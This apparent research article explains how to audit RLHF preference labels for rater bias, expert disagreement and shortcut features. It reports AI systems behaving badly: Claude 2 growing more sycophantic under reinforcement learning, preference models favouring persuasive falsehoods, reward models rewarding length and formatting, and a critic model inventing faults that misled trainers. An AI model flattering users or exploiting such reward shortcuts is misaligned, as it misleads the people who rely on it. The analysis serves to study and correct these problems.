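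No single feature changed the probability that raters would choose an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, though an authoritative tone had a larger one in some versions of the analysis. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers. On the Bradley-Terry scale, moving from 50% to 56% gives an answer a lead of about 0.24, half the gap in the earlier example where 62% of raters preferred agreement. The regression measures correlation, so it can't prove that raters chose an answer because it agreed with the user, although the result held up when the researchers removed other features or parts of the data.

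The researchers also ran a more direct test with 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. A model wrote one paragraph defending each misconception and another correcting it. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without looking anything up, which gave 1,330 judgments. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. To make the test demanding, the researchers chose each misleading paragraph from 4,096 attempts, and they describe no such selection for the corrections. Because the crowdworkers were not the people who held the false belief, their mistakes came more from persuasive writing than from flattery.

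On similar pairs, the preference model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 assistant, scored the misleading paragraph above a bare denial such as "I don't think that's right" 95% of the time. Much of that could reflect a reasonable preference for an answer that gives reasons. But the model also scored the misleading paragraph above a full correction 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions, though it usually scored the correction higher.

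Optimizing against this preference model had mixed results. Best-of-N selection made Claude 1.3 less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to give warmer feedback on work the user liked. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

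### Errors that raters share

Raters may agree only because they share a bias. *Bridging the Gap* (2023) notes that people have common biases in reasoning, and that unclear instructions can lead all the raters to judge something slightly different from what the developers intended. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers considered good. But raters can easily agree when they miss most errors. For example, two raters who each marked 4% of answers at random as containing errors would agree on about 92% of the answers.

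Adding raters mainly makes the verdict more repeatable. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) put the reliability of one person's ratings of text at 0.241, where 1 would mean that raters' scores matched perfectly. It estimates that moderate reliability takes about three times as many ratings and good reliability about nine times as many. It also found that people strongly favored whichever answer came last. Nine raters who all read the answers in the same order would share this bias. Developers can cancel it by randomizing the order, but they can't randomize length or confidence, because both are part of the answer itself.

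Shared working conditions can have a similar effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who proposed that stress may change what raters reward, illustrate this with a calculation. If a fifth of the labels come from stressed raters, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, preference for that kind of answer rises by 3 points across the dataset. Starting from an even split, its fitted reward ends up about 0.12 higher than the alternative's.

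Raters who work in the same place, on the same schedule and for the same vendor may also make related choices. If $N$ raters work in groups of $n$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between choices within a group, the labels carry as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters are worth about 48. The standard error of an evenly split vote is then about 7 percentage points, when a simple count of raters would suggest 1.6. These values are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

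Evidence on the causes of shared error is uneven. Instructions clearly matter. When Hosking and colleagues had raters check for specific errors before giving an overall score, the scores tracked those errors more closely. Evidence that fatigue matters is weaker. Most reports of strain come from content moderation, and *Same Words, Different Judgments* found that longer rating sessions did not reduce data quality. Spending more time may not help much. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the correlation between time spent and accuracy was only about 0.1, but this is a weak test of time pressure because people may take longer over harder questions.

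An auditor with timestamps and rater identities can test for some of these effects. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for preferences that drift during a session, or that change for many raters at once after new instructions. This test would miss a constant cause. If every rater always had three minutes per pair, the resulting bias would look like a stable preference.

### When the cues work and when they fail

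Raters rely on these cues because they are somewhat useful. Reber and Unkelbach argue that ease of processing is a reliable sign of truth as long as most of the statements a person has met are true. Lamparth and colleagues likewise treat surface features as partly informative about quality. Hosking and colleagues themselves found factual errors in 18.6% of answers in complex language and 25.0% of answers in simple language, so raters had some reason to trust complex language.

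Confident wording can also be informative if it matches the model's actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that sounds sure only when the model assigns its answer a high probability, by keeping only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. In those ratings, people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the default explanations.

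A cue that works on average can still fail badly on one kind of prompt. Suppose a tenth of comparisons involve questions that need a one-line reply, and the longer answer is better in 20% of those and 70% of the rest. A rater who always picks the longer answer would be right 65% of the time overall but wrong 80% of the time on questions that need a one-line reply. An auditor can often find such prompts without knowing how anyone voted.

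| What raters notice | What they may take it for | Why it often works | Where to look for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy reading | Truth | Most statements people meet are true | Smooth explanations with one wrong step |
| Length | Effort | Complete answers need space | Questions with short answers |
| Confidence | Competence | Experts often sound sure | Specialist or unsettled questions that raters can't check |
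| Agreement | Quality | Users are often right | Prompts that state a false belief |
| Familiar wording | Good wording | Strange text is often defective | Creative tasks, and exact answers in unusual terms |

The main experiments used models from 2022 to 2024. Those models' error rates are outdated, because current models make fewer simple mistakes. The findings about human raters will probably hold for longer, since people still have little time and can't check most specialist claims. Better models may even make the raters' task harder, because a quick reader is more likely to miss the errors that remain.

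## Measuring label errors by having experts judge again

An auditor who knows which cues mislead raters knows where to look for wrong labels. Measuring how often the labels are wrong, and in which direction, requires more careful judges to compare the same answers again.

### How to run the audit

A simple random sample may contain very few of the pairs that matter. In a stratified sample, the auditor avoids this by dividing the data into groups and drawing a set number of pairs from each. To look for sycophancy, the groups might be prompts that state a false belief, prompts that state a true one, and everything else. The auditor then has to weight the results by each group's real share of the data. Suppose false-belief prompts make up 5% of the data and 62% of their labels are wrong, compared with 20% for the rest. The overall error rate is 22.1%, but without weighting, a sample with equal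 numbers from both groups would give 41%.

The judges should not know which answer the original rater chose, because they might defer to that choice or look for faults in it. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used a good procedure for this, although they checked labels of factual consistency, not preferences. Two of the researchers judged each disputed example independently and in shuffled order, without seeing the original label or the labels from the language models they were testing. They then discussed the examples they disagreed on.

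In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), researchers comparing summaries of Reddit posts agreed with one another 73% of the time at first and about 95% after discussion. Some of that rise may come from one judge persuading another, so an auditor should also keep the verdicts from before the discussion.

Judges also need time and sources. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors reviewing code written by ChatGPT took a median of about fifty minutes per answer and could run the code and consult manuals. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. Even with fifty minutes, the contractors caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than language models did, partly because some contractors didn't know the software libraries involved.

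An auditor can use planted errors in the same way, to measure what share of errors the judges miss. If judges find 70% of the planted errors and report natural errors in 14% of answers, the real rate is about 20%, assuming natural errors are equally hard to find. McAleese and colleagues considered their inserted bugs harder to spot than the natural ones in their test set, so this correction may overestimate the real rate.

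Judges should be able to answer "both are good" or "both are bad". If they must choose between two useless answers, their choice will look like a preference when it may be arbitrary.

### Why one error rate is not enough

Suppose an audit finds that 20% of labels are wrong. Take 100 pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other disagrees. The user is right in 70 of them and wrong in 30. The 20 errors might fall at random, or they might all be cases where the labeler wrongly chose the answer that agrees with the user.

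| | Random errors | Errors that always favor agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels when the user is right (70 pairs) | 14 | 0 |
| Wrong labels when the user is wrong (30 pairs) | 6 | 20 |
| All wrong labels | 20 | 20 |
| Score lead of the correcting answer when the user is wrong | +1.39 | −0.69 |

If the errors are random, 24 of the 30 labels on false beliefs favor the correction. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the correction a lead of ln(24/6), so optimization makes the correction more common. If the errors all favor agreement, only 10 of the 30 labels favor the correction. Its lead is ln(10/20), which is negative, so optimization makes the false answer more common.

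Counting errors by direction can also mislead an auditor. In the random case, 14 of the 20 errors go against agreement because the user is usually right, so an auditor who looked only at the counts would conclude that raters disliked agreement. Calculating a separate error rate for each kind of prompt avoids this mistake. When errors are random, the rate is 20% whether the user is right or wrong. When errors favor agreement, it is 0% on prompts where the user is right and 67% on prompts where the user is wrong.

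### How many pairs an audit needs

In the earlier example, 62% of raters preferred an answer that endorsed a false belief. To detect such a tilt, an auditor can take false-belief pairs on which the experts prefer the correction and count how many of the original labels favor agreement. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of telling 62% apart from an even split. The number of pairs needed is

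$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.62 \times 0.38}}{0.62 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 134$$

Raising the chance of detection to 90% requires 179 pairs. If an audit of 134 pairs found a 62% share, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 54% to 70%.

If false-belief pairs make up 5% of the data, a simple random sample would need about 2,680 pairs to include 134 of them. If two judges each spent fifty minutes on every pair, judging the whole sample would take about 4,500 hours. Judging only the 134 false-belief pairs would take about 220 hours.

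Smaller tilts take more pairs to detect, and telling 56% from an even split takes about 540. A bias can also raise the error rate on one kind of prompt without making most of those labels wrong. To show that a feature raises the error rate from 20% to 30%, an auditor would need about 290 pairs with the feature and 290 without it. All these numbers assume that the original raters chose independently. If they shared a workplace or a set of instructions, the audit needs more pairs.

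### What experts found in HH-RLHF

Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) audited preference labels in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*. They drew 80 pairs each from the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, and three members of their laboratory judged each pair. The majority preferred the response that the dataset labels as rejected in 25% of the pairs and judged both responses bad in another 25%. All three annotators gave different answers on fewer than 5% of the pairs.

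The annotators therefore disagreed with the original rater on at least a third of the pairs for which they named a winner. With 160 pairs, the 25% figure has a confidence interval of about 19% to 32%. Agreement among the annotators was moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper doesn't mention hiding the original labels, and the options "chosen is better" and "rejected is better" refer to them. If the annotators could see those labels, they may have deferred to them or been too ready to find fault with them.

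Yeh and colleagues then read the annotators' notes and identified six sources of unreliable labels:

- The rater made a clear mistake. One user asked for date ideas other than board games, and the rater chose an answer that only talked about board games.
- The question was a matter of taste and gave too little context, such as a request for places to visit in San Diego.
- Raters used different criteria. Some preferred a direct answer, others a clarifying question.
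- Raters used the same criteria but set different thresholds for how bad a flaw had to be.
- Both answers gave harmful advice.
- Both answers were false or irrelevant.

Where the annotators agreed poorly, the researchers attributed the disagreement to taste, criteria or thresholds in 94% of pairs and to clear mistakes in only 2%. Of the "both are bad" pairs, 39% had harmful advice in both answers and 36% had false or irrelevant content. The researchers give no such breakdown for the 25% of pairs where the annotators preferred the rejected answer, so the share of clear mistakes among them is unknown.

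In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) report a higher figure, with over 40% of the chosen answers in a sample from HH-RLHF incorrect. The sample had only 50 items, and the researchers had first used GPT-4o to select questions about mathematics. Even for such questions, a sample this small is consistent with an error rate anywhere from roughly 28% to 54%.

The study also counted wrong answers, but a wrong answer can still be the better of the two. In one pair, the user asks for the square root of 9, and the rater chose "3.16" over "3", which is a wrong preference. In another, the user asks for *z* in 23*z* + 3 = 10, and the rater chose 0.7 over 2.6. The correct value is about 0.3, so both answers are wrong, but the chosen one is closer.

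Neither audit could have detected raters' 62% preference for agreement. If 5% of HH-RLHF pairs involved false beliefs, a sample of 160 would contain about eight such pairs. Raters would have favored agreement in about five of the eight, which could easily happen by chance.

### Audits that check only suspicious labels

Experts are expensive, so some researchers use a model to pick out doubtful labels and check only those. Nahum and colleagues used an ensemble of four language models on 160 examples from each of four datasets. The ensemble's labels differed from the originals on 17.5% to 39.4% of examples, depending on the dataset. After expert review, the researchers counted 6.2% to 21.2% of all labels as wrong.

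A model's disagreement with a label did not prove the label wrong. The experts agreed with the models in 62% of the disputes in one dataset but only 28% in another. When the models' confidence exceeded 95%, though, over two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. Nahum and colleagues assumed that any label the models agreed with was correct, so their totals leave out mistakes that both the raters and the models made.

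*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) applies a similar approach to the test portion of HH-RLHF, with AI models as the final judges. Its method flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs, and one AI judge confirmed 191 errors. When the researchers added two judges from other providers, at least two of the three agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on 38. The paper attributes the differences mainly to how readily each model called a label wrong.

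The 191 errors are 2.2% of the test pairs, but that is not an estimate of the overall error rate. If 5% of the unflagged pairs were also wrong, they would add about 405 errors. An auditor can check for such errors by sending the experts a random sample of unflagged pairs, mixed in with the flagged ones.

The same caution applies to a result about ChatGPT's training data. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out faults in answers, and ran it on a large set of answers that a rater had called "flawless". Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of those cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating.

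The 24% refers only to answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. If it reported problems in half of the answers rated flawless, contractors confirmed serious faults in 12% of all answers with that rating. If it reported problems in a fifth, that share would be about 5%. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the answers that the first had rated flawless.

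The gap between 24% and 6% has at least two possible causes. CriticGPT may have picked out worse answers, and its critiques may have changed how the contractors judged them. To separate these effects, researchers could give the flagged answers to two groups of reviewers and show the critiques to only one. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports that trainers sometimes made labeling mistakes after reading about problems that CriticGPT had invented. McAleese and colleagues also warn that critic models could introduce new, consistent biases into the labels.

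### Allowing for the experts' own mistakes

Experts make mistakes too, so a label isn't necessarily wrong when an expert disagrees with it. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time (±4 points). The raters can't have been wrong in all 23% of the cases where they differed from a researcher.

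A simple model separates the two kinds of mistake. Suppose each comparison has one correct verdict, and raters and experts make their mistakes independently, at rates that are the same for every pair. If two experts agree with probability $g$, and an expert agrees with the label with probability $h$, the label's error rate is

$$e = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{2h-1}{\sqrt{2g-1}}\right)$$

With $g$ = 0.73 and $h$ = 0.77, this gives the raters an error rate of about 10%, less than half of the 23% disagreement. Under the same model, the researchers' error rate is about 16%. If the researchers' agreement were 4 points higher or lower, the estimate for the raters would range from 6% to 13%.

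The formula fails if experts and raters share a bias, because each group would then appear to confirm the other. Agreement among raters doesn't rule out a shared bias either. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, for example, reports 72.6% agreement among the raters who labeled its training data and 77.3% among a separate group, but the raters in each group could still share a bias.

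Comparing raters with experts helped OpenAI improve its labels. In the 2019 study by Ziegler and colleagues, raters agreed with the researchers on 46% of four-way comparisons of Reddit summaries, while the researchers agreed with each other on 60%. Guessing would give 25%, so the raters covered 60% of the distance between guessing and the researchers' agreement with each other. (An appendix table puts the raters' figure at 38%, which would be only 37% of the distance.) Stiennon and colleagues then gave their raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and sent regular feedback. On two-way comparisons, where guessing gives 50%, those raters matched the researchers slightly more often than the researchers matched each other.

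This kind of training teaches raters the researchers' preferences, including any mistaken ones. But judging the comparisons again can also suggest that a suspected rater error was not an error. Ziegler and colleagues had worried that raters liked copied sentences only because copies are quick to check. Stiennon and colleagues found that their raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written reference summary. When the researchers examined those comparisons themselves, they generally agreed with the raters.

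### Why a reward model can't find its own raters' bias

A much cheaper alternative to expert review is to train a reward model on the labels and treat any label that differs from the model's prediction as a mistake. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLTHF* to prepare data for their experiments. They trained the model on all the original human labels, then flipped every label that differed from its prediction, which changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in OpenAI's Reddit summary data. They then used the flipped labels as ground truth.

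To check the result, they trained policies on both versions of the labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. An AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared each policy's answers with those of a model trained only to imitate example answers. Flipping the labels raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on the summaries. With 4,000 test prompts, only the gain on HH-RLHF exceeds sampling error.

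Xu and colleagues conclude that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled. That may be true overall, but flipping can still make a shared bias worse. Suppose 95% of pairs have random label errors at a rate of 20%, and the other 5% are false-belief pairs on which 62% of labels favor agreement. Before any flipping, 77.9% of all labels are right. A reward model trained on enough of this data will score the better answer higher on the ordinary pairs and the agreeing answer higher on the false-belief pairs.

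| | Ordinary pairs (95%) | False-belief pairs (5%) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels before flipping | 80% | 38% | 77.9% |
| Labels flipped | 20% | 38% | 20.9% |
| Correct labels after flipping | 100% | 0% | 95% |

A policy trained on the flipped labels would probably win more comparisons overall. But on false-belief prompts, the procedure would have reversed every label from raters who preferred the truth. The reward gap in favor of agreement started at 0.49, and after the flip it can grow as large as training allows. The share of flipped labels, 20.9%, would not look unusual, because it is close to what Xu and colleagues found in the summary data.

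Methods that score the raters have the same problem. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm that estimates the true preference for each pair from the votes, scores each rater's reliability against those estimates, and repeats until the estimates settle. It then gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agree. This helps against careless raters. But if most raters favor agreement on false-belief prompts, the algorithm will usually take agreement as the true preference and give lower reliability scores to raters who chose the correction.

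A model trained on other data can do better if the people who produced that data don't share the bias. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used an independent reward model to check several public datasets and found a fair number of pairs in which the model scored the rejected answer higher. These included pairs from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated, and HelpSteer, which humans rated. The disagreements give experts a list of pairs to examine, but don't show whether the label or the model is wrong.

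*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a more careful method in which people verify one set of comparisons using guidelines written for each case. The developers use this set to test a reward model trained on AI-made labels, then collect new labels for pairs similar to those it gets wrong. A second reward model, trained only on verified data, helps them select further data. This method can expose a bias in the AI-made labels if the verifiers don't share it.

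### Taste and unstable preferences

Critics of such audits can object that many disagreements are not errors. One visitor to San Diego wants to shop and another wants to see Legoland, so an expert who reverses a label based on that preference only replaces one taste with another. The study by Yeh and colleagues supports this objection, because nearly all of its low-agreement pairs involved taste, criteria or thresholds.

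People may also have no settled preference to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for signs of this in two datasets that use a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers found cases where the same person had rated two very similar items, and called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 19.9% of the matched ratings in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

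In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and the answer were identical both times. The researchers judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of these. For example, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another 14 cases, the researchers thought the rater had formed an opinion on the spot, influenced by whatever seemed important at the time. These are judgments about a small number of cases, which were chosen because the scores differed.

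In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, so the unstable ratings did not act like random label noise, which would vary evenly around a stable average. When the researchers removed the inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters were not necessarily right. Someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could account for part of the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering raters this way would produce better reward models.

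Both datasets use scores, while most preference data records a choice between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their strongest evidence concerns greetings, contested values and harm, so it is less relevant to questions with a correct answer, such as whether two successive discounts of 20% make 40%.

An auditor can keep taste out of the error rate by counting errors only where the experts can check the facts, as with a false belief, a calculation or a citation, and counting matters of taste separately. Asking some of the original raters to judge the same pairs again after a few weeks would show how much of the disagreement comes from unstable choices. That test can't detect a stable bias. Ghafouri and colleagues point this out for raters who consistently apply their own reading of a word like "helpful",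 and the same is true of raters who always reward agreement.

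## Testing preference data for shortcuts, as language benchmarks were tested

Expert review is slow, so an auditor needs faster ways to decide which pairs the experts should see. Researchers developed several between 2018 and 2020, after finding that language models could score well on popular benchmarks without doing the task. The models relied on shortcuts, which are surface features that predict a label but are not what the label is meant to measure. Most of the tests that exposed these shortcuts also work on preference data.

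### Predicting the label from half the input

The benchmarks tested natural language inference (NLI). Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, a model classifies whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 pairs, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The label depends on how the two sentences relate, so the hypothesis alone should reveal little about it.

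Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on two test sets, where always guessing the most common label would score about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0% on SNLI with a neural network and did better than guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. Researchers call this kind of test a partial-input baseline.

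Single words often predicted the label. In SNLI, Poliak and colleagues counted "Nobody" 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" appeared 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, and "tall" appeared 44 times, 93% of them in neutral hypotheses.

Gururangan and colleagues trace these patterns, which they call annotation artifacts, to habits that help crowd workers write quickly. Writing that someone is asleep contradicts almost any activity in a photo. Replacing "dog" with "animal" or deleting words from the premise produces an entailment. Adding a purpose or a reason makes a sentence neutral and longer. Neutral hypotheses had a median length of 9 words, while 60% of entailed ones had 7 or fewer. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment,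 and "outdoors" and "animal" became two of the strongest signs of that label.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that NLI data written by language models also contains artifacts. This matters for preference data because models write most of the answers in it.

A high score from a partial-input baseline doesn't always mean the dataset contains a shortcut. On one dataset, the hypothesis-only model of Poliak and colleagues, which saw only one sentence of each pair, scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models that saw both. Some of that score came from ordinary knowledge, since anyone can guess that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false.

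A low score for a partial-input classifier doesn't show that the data is free of shortcuts either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that some shortcuts are visible only in the full input. In one group of its examples, every hypothesis describes a crying child, and the label is contradiction whenever the premise contains the word "camera". A model that sees both sentences can find this pattern, which a hypothesis-only classifier would miss.

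### Test sets on which the shortcut fails

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a partial-input baseline shows that a cue exists, but not that a model uses it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested directly whether models use such cues. They suspected that models predicted entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. MultiNLI's training data contained 2,158 examples that supported this rule and only 261 that contradicted it.

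The HANS test set has 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. The rule that one sentence implies another if it contains all the same words gives the right label for only half of them. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", although the words match. BERT, one of the strongest models of the time, scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On HANS, depending on the type of overlap, it was right on 95% to 99% of pairs where the rule worked and 4% to 16% of pairs where the rule failed, compared with 50% for guessing.

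McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100%. The improvement did not always extend to kinds of sentence missing from the added data. When the researchers left out entailed passive sentences, BERT got all of those wrong.

Contrast sets apply the same idea to real examples. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test examples, usually changing the correct label. For example, replacing a few phrases turned a negative film review into a positive one. Models scored 5 to 26 points lower on the edited examples across ten datasets. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, while people scored about 94% on both versions. Writing 1,000 such examples took 17 to 50 hours for most datasets.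 Gardner and colleagues warn that doing well on a contrast set doesn't show that a model has no faults.

Other researchers tried to remove the shortcuts from the data. AFLite, the method in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), discards examples that simple classifiers usually label correctly. Filtering SNLI this way typically lowered models' accuracy by 15% to 35%. But the remaining examples can contain new shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues note that if developers delete every contradiction containing "no", the word will appear mostly in entailments and neutral hypotheses, and so will predict those labels.

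### Baselines for preference data

In preference data, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and raters disagree too often for any model to reach 100%. It is therefore useful to compare a shortcut baseline with a full reward model on the same pairs. One such baseline, a regression by Sharma and colleagues, used only 23 features and did about as well as a large preference model.

**Length alone.** The simplest rule predicts that the longer answer wins. Published results vary a lot:

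- In the human preference data studied in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Length alone could not separate them effectively.
- *PIKA* (2025) had a reward model choose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. It chose the longest 30.8% of the time, when random choice would give 20%. The paper concludes that length was not the dominant factor, but the preference is well beyond chance.
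- *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found reward scores strongly correlated with length on three datasets. Only one of these used direct human comparisons. The labels in the others came from upvotes or from the way the answers were generated.

An average near 50% can hide large effects that cancel out. If the longer answer won 60% of comparisons about advice and 40% of those about dangerous requests, and each made up half the data, always picking the longer answer would score 50%. An auditor should therefore run the test separately for each kind of prompt. A high score doesn't prove a bias, since some users explicitly ask for longer answers, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) observes.

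*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares a full reward model with a simple classifier that predicts which of two answers people prefer without seeing the prompt. The classifier is fitted to the difference between the two answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The table gives the results on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. LMArena is a public website where people vote on chatbot answers, and Community Alignment and PRISM are collections of conversations about values.

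| Dataset | Answers only | Full reward model |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 0.770 | 0.833 |

On LMArena, the prompt added almost nothing. This result is less alarming than it would be in NLI, because an answer often reveals the question. For example, an answer that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" makes most of the request clear. Movva and colleagues had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, where the prompt should matter most.

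This baseline misses sycophancy. "The price is 60 dollars" agrees with a user who proposed 60 dollars and corrects one who proposed 64. As with "camera" in the premise, the pattern is visible only in the full input. To test for sycophancy, an auditor has to add a feature that compares the answer with the prompt, such as whether the answer endorses the user's stated belief.

An auditor can test whether formatting alone predicts preferences by replacing every word with a placeholder, keeping the headings, bullet points, bold type and line breaks, and training a classifier on what is left. Movva and colleagues ran a different test, which measured the effect of formatting with length held constant. On LMArena, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's predicted win rate by 19 percentage points. On Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the predicted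 win rate by 48 points, although an estimated 18% of raters there preferred paragraphs.

A feature with a large effect can still make a weak baseline. The two answers differ in formatting in 45% of pairs. Suppose the 19 points mean that the formatted answer wins 59.5% of those pairs. A rule that picks the formatted answer there and guesses on the rest would be right on 54.3% of the whole dataset. The auditor should report accuracy both on the pairs where the feature differs and on the whole dataset.

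Answer order is also worth checking. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, with no preference in the rest.

### Finding features nobody thought to test

Each of these baselines tests a feature the auditor already suspects. Movva and colleagues developed a three-step method that proposes features from the data.

1. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two answers' embeddings into a few components. It learns 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
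2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results match the feature's values better than chance would.
3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes the probability that an answer wins, with length held constant.

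An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025), asks a language model to propose principles that would explain the raters' choices. Movva and colleagues compared the ten leading features from each method on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features from their own method, 43 were statistically significant predictors of the labels, compared with 28 of 50 from the earlier method.

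Two of their findings show why a person needs to interpret the features. On Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. Most of the raters described themselves as politically center or left, so hostility to the subject is unlikely to explain the drop. The examples suggest that raters disliked answers that brought up sustainability when the user hadn't asked about it. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. The raters were probably right to reject it, but a reward model could learn to penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it.

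On LMArena, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points. When the researchers read the pairs where this feature was strongest, they found answers that correctly refused toxic requests losing to answers that often contained unsafe material. They judged these labels to be wrong, reversed up to 1,000 of them, and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety part of the RewardBench 2 test was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for a model trained on the original labels and 25% for guessing. Its performance on the rest of the test did not clearly change.

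Like the regression by Sharma and colleagues, this one finds only correlations, and *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) notes that answers usually differ in many ways at once. A reward model can learn a correlation whether or not it is causal, so this limitation matters less for an audit.

Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem. The features captured 93% of the full reward model's advantage over guessing on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. They also come from the answers alone, so they would probably miss cases where an answer agrees with a user's false belief. So finding no worrying features is only weak evidence that a dataset is sound.

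### Where the comparison with benchmarks fails

Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts do not make any particular example incorrect. A sentence about sleeping dogs does contradict one about running dogs, and the problem is how often such sentences occur. Preference labels, however, can be both predictable and wrong, so an auditor has to build and read the tests differently.

A contrast set for the coat with two successive 20% discounts could have two versions. The user proposes the wrong price, $60, in the first and the right price, $64, in the second. Each version comes with an answer that agrees and an answer that disagrees. A reward model that always favors agreement ranks the answers correctly only in the second version, so it scores 50% if the labels are based on the arithmetic. But if most raters also favor agreement and the auditor uses their majority verdicts as labels, the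 same model scores 100%.

The labels for such a test must therefore come from outside the rater pool, for example from a calculation, a reliable reference work or experts. Gardner and colleagues similarly recommended that the designers of a benchmark dataset write its contrast sets themselves, and warned that collecting more data would only capture similar biases.

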